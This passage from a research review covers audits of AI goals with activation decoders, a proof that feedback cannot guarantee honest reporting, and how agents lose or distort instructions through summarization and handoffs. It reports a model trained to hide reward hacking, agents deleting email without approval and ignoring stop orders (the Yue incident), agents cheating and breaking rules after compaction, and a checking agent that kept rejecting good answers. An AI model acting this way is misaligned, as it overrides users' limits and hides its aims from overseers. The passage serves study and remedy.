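An auditor can usually read the text that the model processed, so a decoder is useful only if it adds information beyond that text. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether two older kinds of decoder do this. The decoders received the activations of Llama 3.1 8B as it read, for example, a country's name, and answered questions such as which currency the country uses. The better decoder averaged 64% across six types of question, but the same language model also averaged 64% when given only the text and the question. When Li and colleagues tested facts that the decoder had learned and the model under study had not, the decoder often answered from its own knowledge.

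This is a serious problem for reading goals, because a decoder that has learned from its training how assistants are supposed to behave could describe the email assistant as checking for approval even when the activation contains no such information.

Bazzani and Mossing found a case where decoding did help. They asked Qwen3-8B to infer a blogger's age, the period of a book, or an essay writer's native language. For almost all of the 32 ways of phrasing each question, the model did better with descriptions of its own activations than with the text, so the descriptions contained information that it had but couldn't report. Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model, did much better with the text alone than Qwen3-8B did with either the text or the descriptions.

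Another of their tests came closer to measuring motives. Qwen3-8B saw 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked, then one with a wrong option marked. If it answered the last question incorrectly, a judge had to tell from the decoded activation whether the mark had misled it. Performance stopped improving after the first fifth of training, and none of the improved autoencoders helped. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in different circumstances. If so, activations would be a poor source for goals, which are largely a matter of what an agent would do in such cases.

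More encouraging evidence comes from a model with a planted goal. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audited a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier researchers had trained to exploit errors in a reward model, the program that grades replies during training, and to hide that it did so. Claude had learned about these errors from documents describing a fictional Oxford study, which claimed, for example, that reward models give higher grades to recipes with chocolate. Investigating agents with the autoencoder could discover the motive without seeing this training data. Typically, an agent got Claude to add chocolate to a recipe, then found descriptions that linked the choice to known reward-model biases. Agents with an older tool, the sparse autoencoder, did not reliably succeed.

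The autoencoder began as a copy of the audited model, so it may have drawn partly on its own memory of the fictional study. The result also depended on the layer, since autoencoders that read a later layer never mentioned reward models. An auditor who finds no sign of a hidden goal therefore can't conclude that there is none.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used descriptions to change a model's answers. They told Claude Opus 4.6 that even numbers earned a reward, then asked for an odd number, and it usually gave an even one. They edited the description of one activation to say that even numbers incurred a penalty, reconstructed activations from the original and edited descriptions, and added the difference to the model's activation. Odd answers became much more common. Šekrst and Geld accept that the activation influenced the choice, but point out that it could represent a belief, the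 task instructions or a disposition towards a certain output. An auditor needs to distinguish between these to identify the model's goal.

### Why feedback can't guarantee honest answers

Developers could instead train a model to report honestly by rewarding it for correct answers. But they also want answers to questions they can't check. *Eliciting latent knowledge* is the problem of finding a training method that produces a capable model that reports what it believes even on those questions. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that feedback on behaviour can't guarantee this.

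A diagram of variables that cause one another represents the world. The developers observe some of these variables, and the rest are *latent* to them. The model answers questions about a variable, and an evaluator rewards answers that match the evaluator's own best guess. An answer is *truthful* if it is correct and *honest* if it is the most probable one according to the model's beliefs. A model that is capable and well-informed enough will be truthful whenever it is honest, so rewarding true answers seems a reasonable way to encourage honesty.

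Suppose a developer trains the email assistant to say whether a deleted message is still recoverable, and checks its answers against the mail server's log. The assistant has enough other evidence to work out the truth. Two policies are possible:

- **Honest reporting:** give the assistant's best guess about the message.
- **Evaluation simulation:** give the answer that the developer will infer from the log.

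If the log is always right during training, the honest policy and the simulator give the same answers and earn the same reward, so training that selects only by reward may produce either one. After deployment, the log might list an erased message as recoverable. The honest policy would still report that the message is gone, while the simulator would repeat the log's mistake. If the log had made predictable mistakes during training, the simulator would have earned more reward. Friedl and colleagues prove that, in that case, every fully capable model would be a simulator.

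The proof concerns questions about the world, but a similar ambiguity would affect questions about the assistant's own goal. If a developer rewards believable answers, the assistant has as much reason to report the goal the developer expects as to report its actual goal.

Friedl and colleagues assume that the model and its developers describe the world with the same variables and that every question clearly refers to one of them. Dropping this assumption would make the problem harder, although a natural latent would at least have a counterpart in both descriptions. Three other conditions leave possible ways out:

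- **The evaluator makes mistakes in some situation outside training.** Better instruments or wider training could shrink the set of such situations, though developers are unlikely ever to observe everything they want to ask about.
- **The training method is indifferent between equally successful policies.** Real methods favour some policies over others. A developer could rely on this only with evidence that the method favours honest reporting over simulation.
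- **The feedback depends only on behaviour.** Friedl and colleagues suggest that future work could use interpretability methods, such as activation decoders and probes, to provide feedback.

The theorem also rules out only a guarantee of success. It gives no estimate of how often training would produce a simulator, so a method could still work most of the time.

The ambiguity can remain even when the developer looks inside the network. If the developer fits a probe to activations only from cases where the log was right, the probe may learn to detect either whether the message is recoverable or whether the log lists it as recoverable. To tell which it learned, the developer needs at least one case where they know the log is wrong.

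## How agents lose instructions when they restate them

A goal can also change while it stays in ordinary language. An agent built on a language model keeps its instructions in its *context*, the text the model reads before each response. Over a long task, the agent rewrites this text many times in summaries, plans and messages to other agents. *Specification drift* is the growing difference between the user's original goal and the version the agent works from. Both versions are plain English, so no parser can reject a bad rewrite, and the user often never sees the rewritten text.

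### What a summary leaves out

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its *context window*. When the history of a task approaches that limit, the software that runs the agent has a language model summarize the history, and the agent continues from the summary. This is *compaction*. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, write the condition that triggers it as

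ℓ(H) ≥ αL,

where ℓ(H) is the length of the history in tokens, L is the size of the window and α is a fraction that the designer chooses. With a window of 128,000 tokens and α = 0.8, compaction starts at 102,400 tokens. According to Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, most agent software waits until the window is 90% to 95% full.

Which instructions survive when an agent summarizes its history depends partly on the prompt used to request the summary. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, collected 29 of these compaction prompts from widely used agent systems, and 21 of them call for decisions or next steps. This helps an agent resume a half-finished job, but it puts side constraints at risk, because the task still makes sense without them. For example, a summary could list every newsletter the assistant has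 read and every one still to check, but omit the instruction "delete nothing I have not approved".

Compaction is lossy, so the test for merged states applies to it. If a history with the approval rule and a history without it produce the same summary, the assistant cannot tell which history it had and will behave the same way after both, even though it is allowed to delete freely only when the rule is absent.

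### The Yue incident

In February 2026, Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, described losing control of an agent that was tidying her email (reproduced in Willison, 2026). She had asked OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, to look through an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and had added, "don't action until I tell you to." The same request had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was far larger, and Yue says its size triggered compaction and the agent lost the instruction during compaction.

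The agent then started running commands to delete mail in bulk. A screenshot shows Yue telling it to stop three times between 6:01 and 6:03 p.m. as it continued. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer running it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says that the agent "attempted to delete" emails, and attributes the explanation to Yue.

Her diagnosis of a lost instruction plausibly explains why the agent started deleting, but not why it continued after three new messages, which the earlier compaction can't have removed.

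Wang and colleagues built an experiment around the incident. An agent running on the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b could list, read and delete emails, but was required to suggest deletions and wait for the user's approval before making them. After 100,000 tokens, the software compacted the history and a scripted user told the agent to continue, without authorizing any deletion. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted emails afterwards in 30 sessions.

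Only 25 of the 100 summaries included the instruction. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary left it out (37%), and in 2 of the 25 where the summary included it (8%).

Repeating the instruction in the user's first message after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. The summaries may explain the remaining deletions. In one session, the summary had turned a request for suggestions into a task of deleting promotional and spam emails, so the agent would have had both a reminder to wait and an apparent order to delete.

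### How much survives

For their main test, Wang and colleagues wrote 15 side constraints and added each to 50 histories, giving 750 cases for each kind of history and each compaction method. The histories were chats, tool-using sessions and long research tasks, usually about 100,000 tokens long, with the constraint in the user's first message. On average, 17% of the constraints survived compaction.

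Summarizers kept far more constraints when the history was shorter, and some kept about 90% at 10,000 tokens. Constraints near the end of the history usually survived more often, perhaps because they were closer to the request for a summary. Emphatic wording also helped, but not enough. For one summarizer in tool-using sessions, calling the instruction important and saying it applied for the rest of the session raised the survival rate from 9% to 24%. Instructions about how to work through a problem survived least often.

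*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) provides the best evidence that the missing rule causes the misbehaviour. Seven models received rules such as "send no email outside the company" and later a request that would break them. No model broke a rule that was still in its context. After a compaction with a tight word limit, the models broke the rules in 30% of cases, compared with 47% when they had never received the rules.

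Long histories might lead models to break a rule even when it is still there, so Chen ran a further test with one model, GLM-5.1. It never broke the rule when given an uncompressed history of 5,900 tokens. It broke the rule 60% of the time when given a summary that omitted it, but never after Chen restored the rule to that same summary.

Chen also had models act on each other's summaries. GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7% of cases when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from those of DeepSeek-V4-Flash. DeepSeek's rate fell from 93% with its own summaries to 13% with GLM's. A developer who tests an agent and then switches to a cheaper summarizer could therefore end up with an agent that breaks rules far more often than it did in the test.

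How much compaction weakens a rule depends on the kind of rule and where it is in the context. Compaction raised violations of company-specific rules, such as a $100 spending limit, by 50 percentage points, but violations of general safety rules, such as not revealing someone's social security number, rose by only 6. Models are trained to refuse many harmful requests, so the general rules are also encoded in the weights, while a user's own rule may exist only in the context. Agent software often exempts the *system message*, a block of standing instructions at the start of the context, from compaction. A rule placed there was as effective after compaction as before, but when the same rule was in a user's message, violations rose by 50 points.

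### Why benchmark scores can hide the loss

These results seem hard to reconcile with Salle and colleagues' finding that compaction does little harm to some frontier models. They gave agents hours-long tasks, such as reproducing research papers and rebuilding command-line programs from scratch, and varied how early compaction started. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether compaction started at 160,000 tokens or 380,000. The older GPT-5.3-Codex's score on reproducing papers fell from about 0.60 to 0.38 when compaction started earlier.

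Agents rebuilding a program had three rules against cheating: no copying the original, no internet access, and no wrapping or adapting the original instead of writing new code. The compaction prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist, but the first summary still omitted an average of 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Each summary builds on the last, so a missing rule rarely comes back.

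The loss, however, is slower than a constant rate would predict. If every summary dropped 31% of the remaining rules, an average of about 0.08 rules out of three would be left after ten rounds, but about one was left. One likely reason is that the models differ so much. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 rules per summary, while Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51.

Salle and colleagues then examined 44 real coding sessions, which contained 269 requirements that users had stated before a compaction. The summaries kept 81% of these, but the losses were very uneven:

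| Instructions | Source | Kept in the summary |
|---|---|---|
| What to build, in real coding sessions | Salle and colleagues | 93.8% |
| How to work, in real coding sessions | Salle and colleagues | 64.1% |
| What to leave alone, in real coding sessions | Salle and colleagues | 63.2% |
| Three rules against cheating, first summary | Salle and colleagues | About 69% |
| Side constraints found in real software requests | Wang and colleagues | At most 28.6% |
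| Side constraints added to long histories | Wang and colleagues | 17% |

The studies agree that compaction puts instructions about conduct at more risk than instructions about the result. Salle and colleagues attribute this to what an agent can recover. If it forgets which functions it has written, it can open the file and look, but if it forgets that it mustn't use the internet, it can't find that rule in its folder. A benchmark that scores the finished program therefore measures mostly what the agent can recover, and a good score is weak evidence that the rules are still in the context.

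Part of the remaining gap, between 17% and roughly 64%, probably comes from the models, since Wang and colleagues mostly tested smaller open-weight ones. Their method may also exaggerate the loss. They made each chat history by joining about 128 separate conversations, and a summarizer might reasonably assume that an instruction from the first conversation no longer applied in the last. But constraints were also rare in summaries of the research histories, each of which came from a single continuous task, so joining conversations can't fully explain the loss.

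An agent that loses a rule also won't necessarily break it. The agents that cheated in the program-rebuilding runs started before the first compaction, so lost rules can't explain why they started.

### Goals that the summary adds

A summarizer asked for "next steps" may work out a plan of its own, and the agent that reads the summary can't tell this plan from the user's instructions. Min and Chen studied 667 summaries that OpenClaw's summarizer wrote during tasks with simulated apps. They used an automatic judge to check whether each entry had a source in the apps' output or in the previous summary. The judge found no source for 3.4% of exact identifiers (such as names and account numbers), 21.0% of decisions, 67.7% of open to-do items and 86.1% of pending user requests.

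Those last figures probably overstate how many requests the summarizer invented. The check didn't count the user's original message as a source, because the agent could still read it after compaction, so an accurate restatement of the task would count as unsupported. The judge also tends to reject entries that do have a source.

Min and Chen traced each of 35 failed runs to the action that caused the failure, and in 29 of them the agent had been carrying out a specific summary entry. App output didn't support 22 of these entries and contradicted 3. In one task, the user wanted to reply to a friend with movie titles "as per their request". In the summary, this became a to-do item to send the friend the list of movies, and the agent sent every title it had found, including ones the friend hadn't asked for.

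This entry kept the task but lost its condition, the most common pattern, found in 15 of the 29 cases. In 5 others, the summary added an instruction to report a result that nobody had requested, so checking a summary for omissions isn't enough. Successful runs may also have followed unsupported entries, so the count doesn't measure how dangerous a typical one is.

The additions are also hard to eliminate. Only about a fifth of the unsupported decisions and to-do items reappeared in the next summary, but the summarizer kept adding new ones, so each new summary contained about four.

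### Handoffs between agents

In a larger system, one agent may review a request, a second may write a plan and a third may carry it out, often seeing only the note it receives. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to a requirement that the first agent has correctly identified.

In one of their examples, a user wants to send a summary to an outside vendor before a deadline, and the reviewer notices that the required security approval is missing. The handoff note still mentions the approval but describes it as a formality that can follow later. The last agent acknowledges that the approval is missing and tries to send the summary anyway. The agents have passed on every fact but no longer treat the approval as a condition for sending the summary. The first section called this kind of error a reinterpretation.

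Sun and colleagues say that a handoff *deactivates* a requirement if it weakens or loses the requirement's power to block an action. They compared several kinds of handoff:

| Type of handoff | Requirement deactivated | Agent chose the forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| States the requirement in full | 0% | 0% |
| Puts the plan or deadline first | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Repeats that the risk is low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
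| Leaves the approval for the next agent to settle | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Goes through several rounds of summarizing | 97.2% | 31.9% |

The percentages in the table show the effect of each wording once it is in the note. They are not estimates of how often ordinary handoffs fail, because the researchers designed most of the handoffs to put pressure on the requirement, and the last agent's standing policy was to proceed despite a mere caveat.

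They describe a complete requirement as having four parts: an order to stop, the missing condition, the person who can supply it, and what to do in the meantime. For the email assistant, this would be "Do not delete this message. The user has not approved it. Only the user can approve it. Until then, leave it in place and ask." Adding all four parts to a set of damaged handoffs reduced the rate of forbidden actions from 85.2% to zero. In a separate comparison, the order to stop was enough by itself, while naming only the missing approval left the rate at 73.4%.

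Telling the last agent to check its authorization worked almost as well, cutting forbidden actions from 85.2% to 1.6%. But the requirement was still deactivated in the note in 95.3% of cases. A test of only the final action would miss this error, and the next agent to receive the same note might not check its authorization.

Ordinary handoffs also lose details that the task depends on. In *AppSci-Bench*, Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026) had language models build AI agents for a simulated business customer. In their own system, a lead agent interviewed the customer and delegated the programming to a second agent, which saw only the lead agent's written instructions. In 29 of 292 builds, or 9.9%, those instructions left out "file_data", the exact name of the field that would contain attached files. In one of these builds, the lead agent wrote that the text was "whatever is in the input".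 The resulting program checked three other field names and never read the contract it was supposed to review.

The field mattered in only 126 of the builds, and 23% of those lost its name. The count covers only this one detail, because a program can search for an exact name but can't easily search for a missing nuance. Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 never lost the name, while the weakest model, GPT-OSS-120B, lost it in 8 of 18 builds. This kind of loss tends to show up in testing, because the finished program can't read its files. A test may not reveal that an assistant has lost the approval rule, because the mailbox can still end up as tidy as the test requires.

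An agent can also receive the overall goal intact but give too much weight to its own part. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes a checking agent that kept rejecting good answers because it accepted only those beyond all doubt. The other agents had to keep revising as a result.

### Users who change their minds

An agent can also get a goal wrong by keeping an instruction that the user has since changed. Suppose a user asks the email assistant to delete newsletters older than 90 days, then changes this to 180 days, then asks it to keep the museum's newsletters, and finally says it can delete those too. The correct goal is now to delete all newsletters older than 180 days. A summary that preserved everything the user said would contain two age limits and an exception that no longer applies.

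*When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *intent drift* for cases where outdated parts of a request still influence an agent's answer. Its benchmark, IntentFlux, turns tasks with known solutions, such as programming and mathematics problems, into conversations in which a simulated user adds, replaces and withdraws requirements. The benchmark includes a withdrawn requirement only if obeying it would change the grade.

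On 627 tasks, the average score fell from 0.476 to 0.384 as the number of replaced or withdrawn requirements rose from about 1.6 to 4.7 per conversation. Both figures come from conversations with changes, so the drop doesn't measure the full effect of changing a request. A comparison on 125 tasks gives a closer estimate, with models scoring 0.778 when they received the final request in a single message and 0.469 when they had to work it out from a conversation in which the request changed.

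Length explains little of this difference. In conversations with just as many turns but no changes, the score was 0.734. However, those conversations stated the whole task in the first message, so some of the remaining gap may come from having to piece a request together, not from continuing to follow old requirements. The effect also varied by task, and scores on one set of function-calling tasks rose slightly as changes increased.

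Summarizing the conversation didn't solve the problem. One model scored 0.367 with the full history, and 0.354 and 0.392 with two compaction systems. A summary can faithfully include both "90 days" and "180 days" and leave the agent to decide which is current. It can also keep conclusions based on the old instruction. If the agent has already listed the newsletters older than 90 days, that list may remain in the summary after the 90-day limit has been removed.

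### Lost instructions and misattached ones

An agent can keep an instruction through every restatement and still apply it to the wrong thing. Suppose the mailbox contains the March and April issues of a newsletter, and the user approves deleting the March issue. If this is summarized as "the user approved deleting the newsletter", the assistant may delete the April issue instead. The approval rule is still in the context, so the assistant would pass a check for lost constraints. In the notation of the first section, the formula ¬delete(m) W yes(m) is intact, but the assistant has recorded yes for the wrong m.

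Several of the studies give examples of such errors. Sun and colleagues describe a handoff in which approval for one support ticket carried over to a copy of it, because the note left out the fact that the approval was not transferable. In IntentFlux, agents that had to replace a value in a function call often put the new value in the wrong slot.

Arjmandi (2026), in *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, calls the two failures *commitment drift* and *binding drift*, and argues that they need different repairs. In Arjmandi's system for playing simple video games, ordinary code stores the agent's current plan and works out which object each action affects. When the stored plan was removed, the rate at which the agent departed from its plan rose from 0% to 100%, while the rate of actions on the wrong object stayed at zero.

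The distinction is useful, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. In the runs without the store, the software calculated a plan for comparison but didn't show it to the agent, so we would expect the agent not to follow it. The main result also comes from one game and a handful of runs, and the agent didn't complete a level in any of the 52 runs. The zero rate for wrong objects is more informative. Arjmandi attributes it to the code, which checks where each action lands instead of relying on the model to remember.

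### Remedies

The most direct way to avoid losing constraints is to store them separately from the summary. Wang and colleagues used a small language model to read only the user's messages, copy any side constraints into a list, and attach that list to every summary. The list contained 90% to 95% of the constraints, depending on the type of history. On two-option questions that tested whether a model would obey the constraint, accuracy rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. Asking the summarizer itself to look out for constraints helped less, and its summaries of chat histories kept fewer than 40% of them.

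Chen tested a similar method, which puts the rule back into the context after each compaction. It reduced violations to zero for all seven models, using about 47 tokens. For handoffs, Srivastava and colleagues likewise recommend passing on the specification as a file instead of having one agent describe it to another. When three of the models also worked in coding tools that let the programming agent read such a file directly, none of their programs failed to read attachments.

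Exact copies still have weaknesses. The software has to recognize a constraint before it can copy it, and 5% to 10% of lists omit the rule, which is too many when the user can't restore the mailbox. An agent may also read the rule and disobey it, as in the 13 sessions where a reminder failed to prevent deletions. The method that Wang and colleagues describe adds constraints to the list but never removes them, so the list will still contain a constraint after the user withdraws it. A method meant to prevent forgetting could therefore make intent drift worse.

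Zhang and colleagues address that problem with StateForge, which keeps a list of the requirements that currently apply. After each user message, a language model updates the list, removing anything the user has replaced or withdrawn and any conclusions based on it. This raised the average score from 0.367 to 0.467. Giving the agent a perfectly accurate list raised it to 0.549, still far below the 0.778 for a single clear request. The old requirements were still in the conversation history and may have continued to mislead the agent even when it had the correct list.

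It is also unclear how much the list itself contributes. The researchers found no statistically reliable difference between StateForge and ordinary recaps that used as many model calls and tokens. A user can get a similar benefit by restating the whole request before the agent acts. In a separate test with simulated services such as food delivery, a final restatement removed the measured loss in partial scores.

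Min and Chen's method deletes unsupported additions. It splits each summary into entries, checks each one for a source, and removes those that have none. It increased the share of tasks that an agent completed in all three attempts by 2.1% to 8.9%, without using more of the agent's tokens. Because it only deletes, it can't restore a lost constraint, and it could even remove one. The method assumes that the user's original message stays in the context, so it doesn't treat that message as a source. In a system that compacts the user's messages too, an instruction such as "delete nothing I have not approved" might have no support in any app's output, so the check would have to count the user's words as a source to keep it.

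Shen and colleagues add a second model that monitors the agent and intervenes when it seems to be straying from the goal. After training, this supervisor raised scores on search questions by 6.7 points while intervening about once per task, but an untrained one added only 1.8 points and made a team of agents perform worse. The supervisor also needs a copy of the goal that compaction hasn't changed.

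These remedies can work together because they address different errors. For the newsletter task, the software could store the approval rule word for word, keep a separate list of what the user currently wants, and delete to-do items that nobody asked for. The assistant could still apply the March approval to the April issue. To prevent that, the mail program could record each approval under the message's unique identifier and refuse to delete any message without a recorded approval. The assistant then couldn't break the rule even if it forgot it, provided the program had recorded the user's answers correctly.
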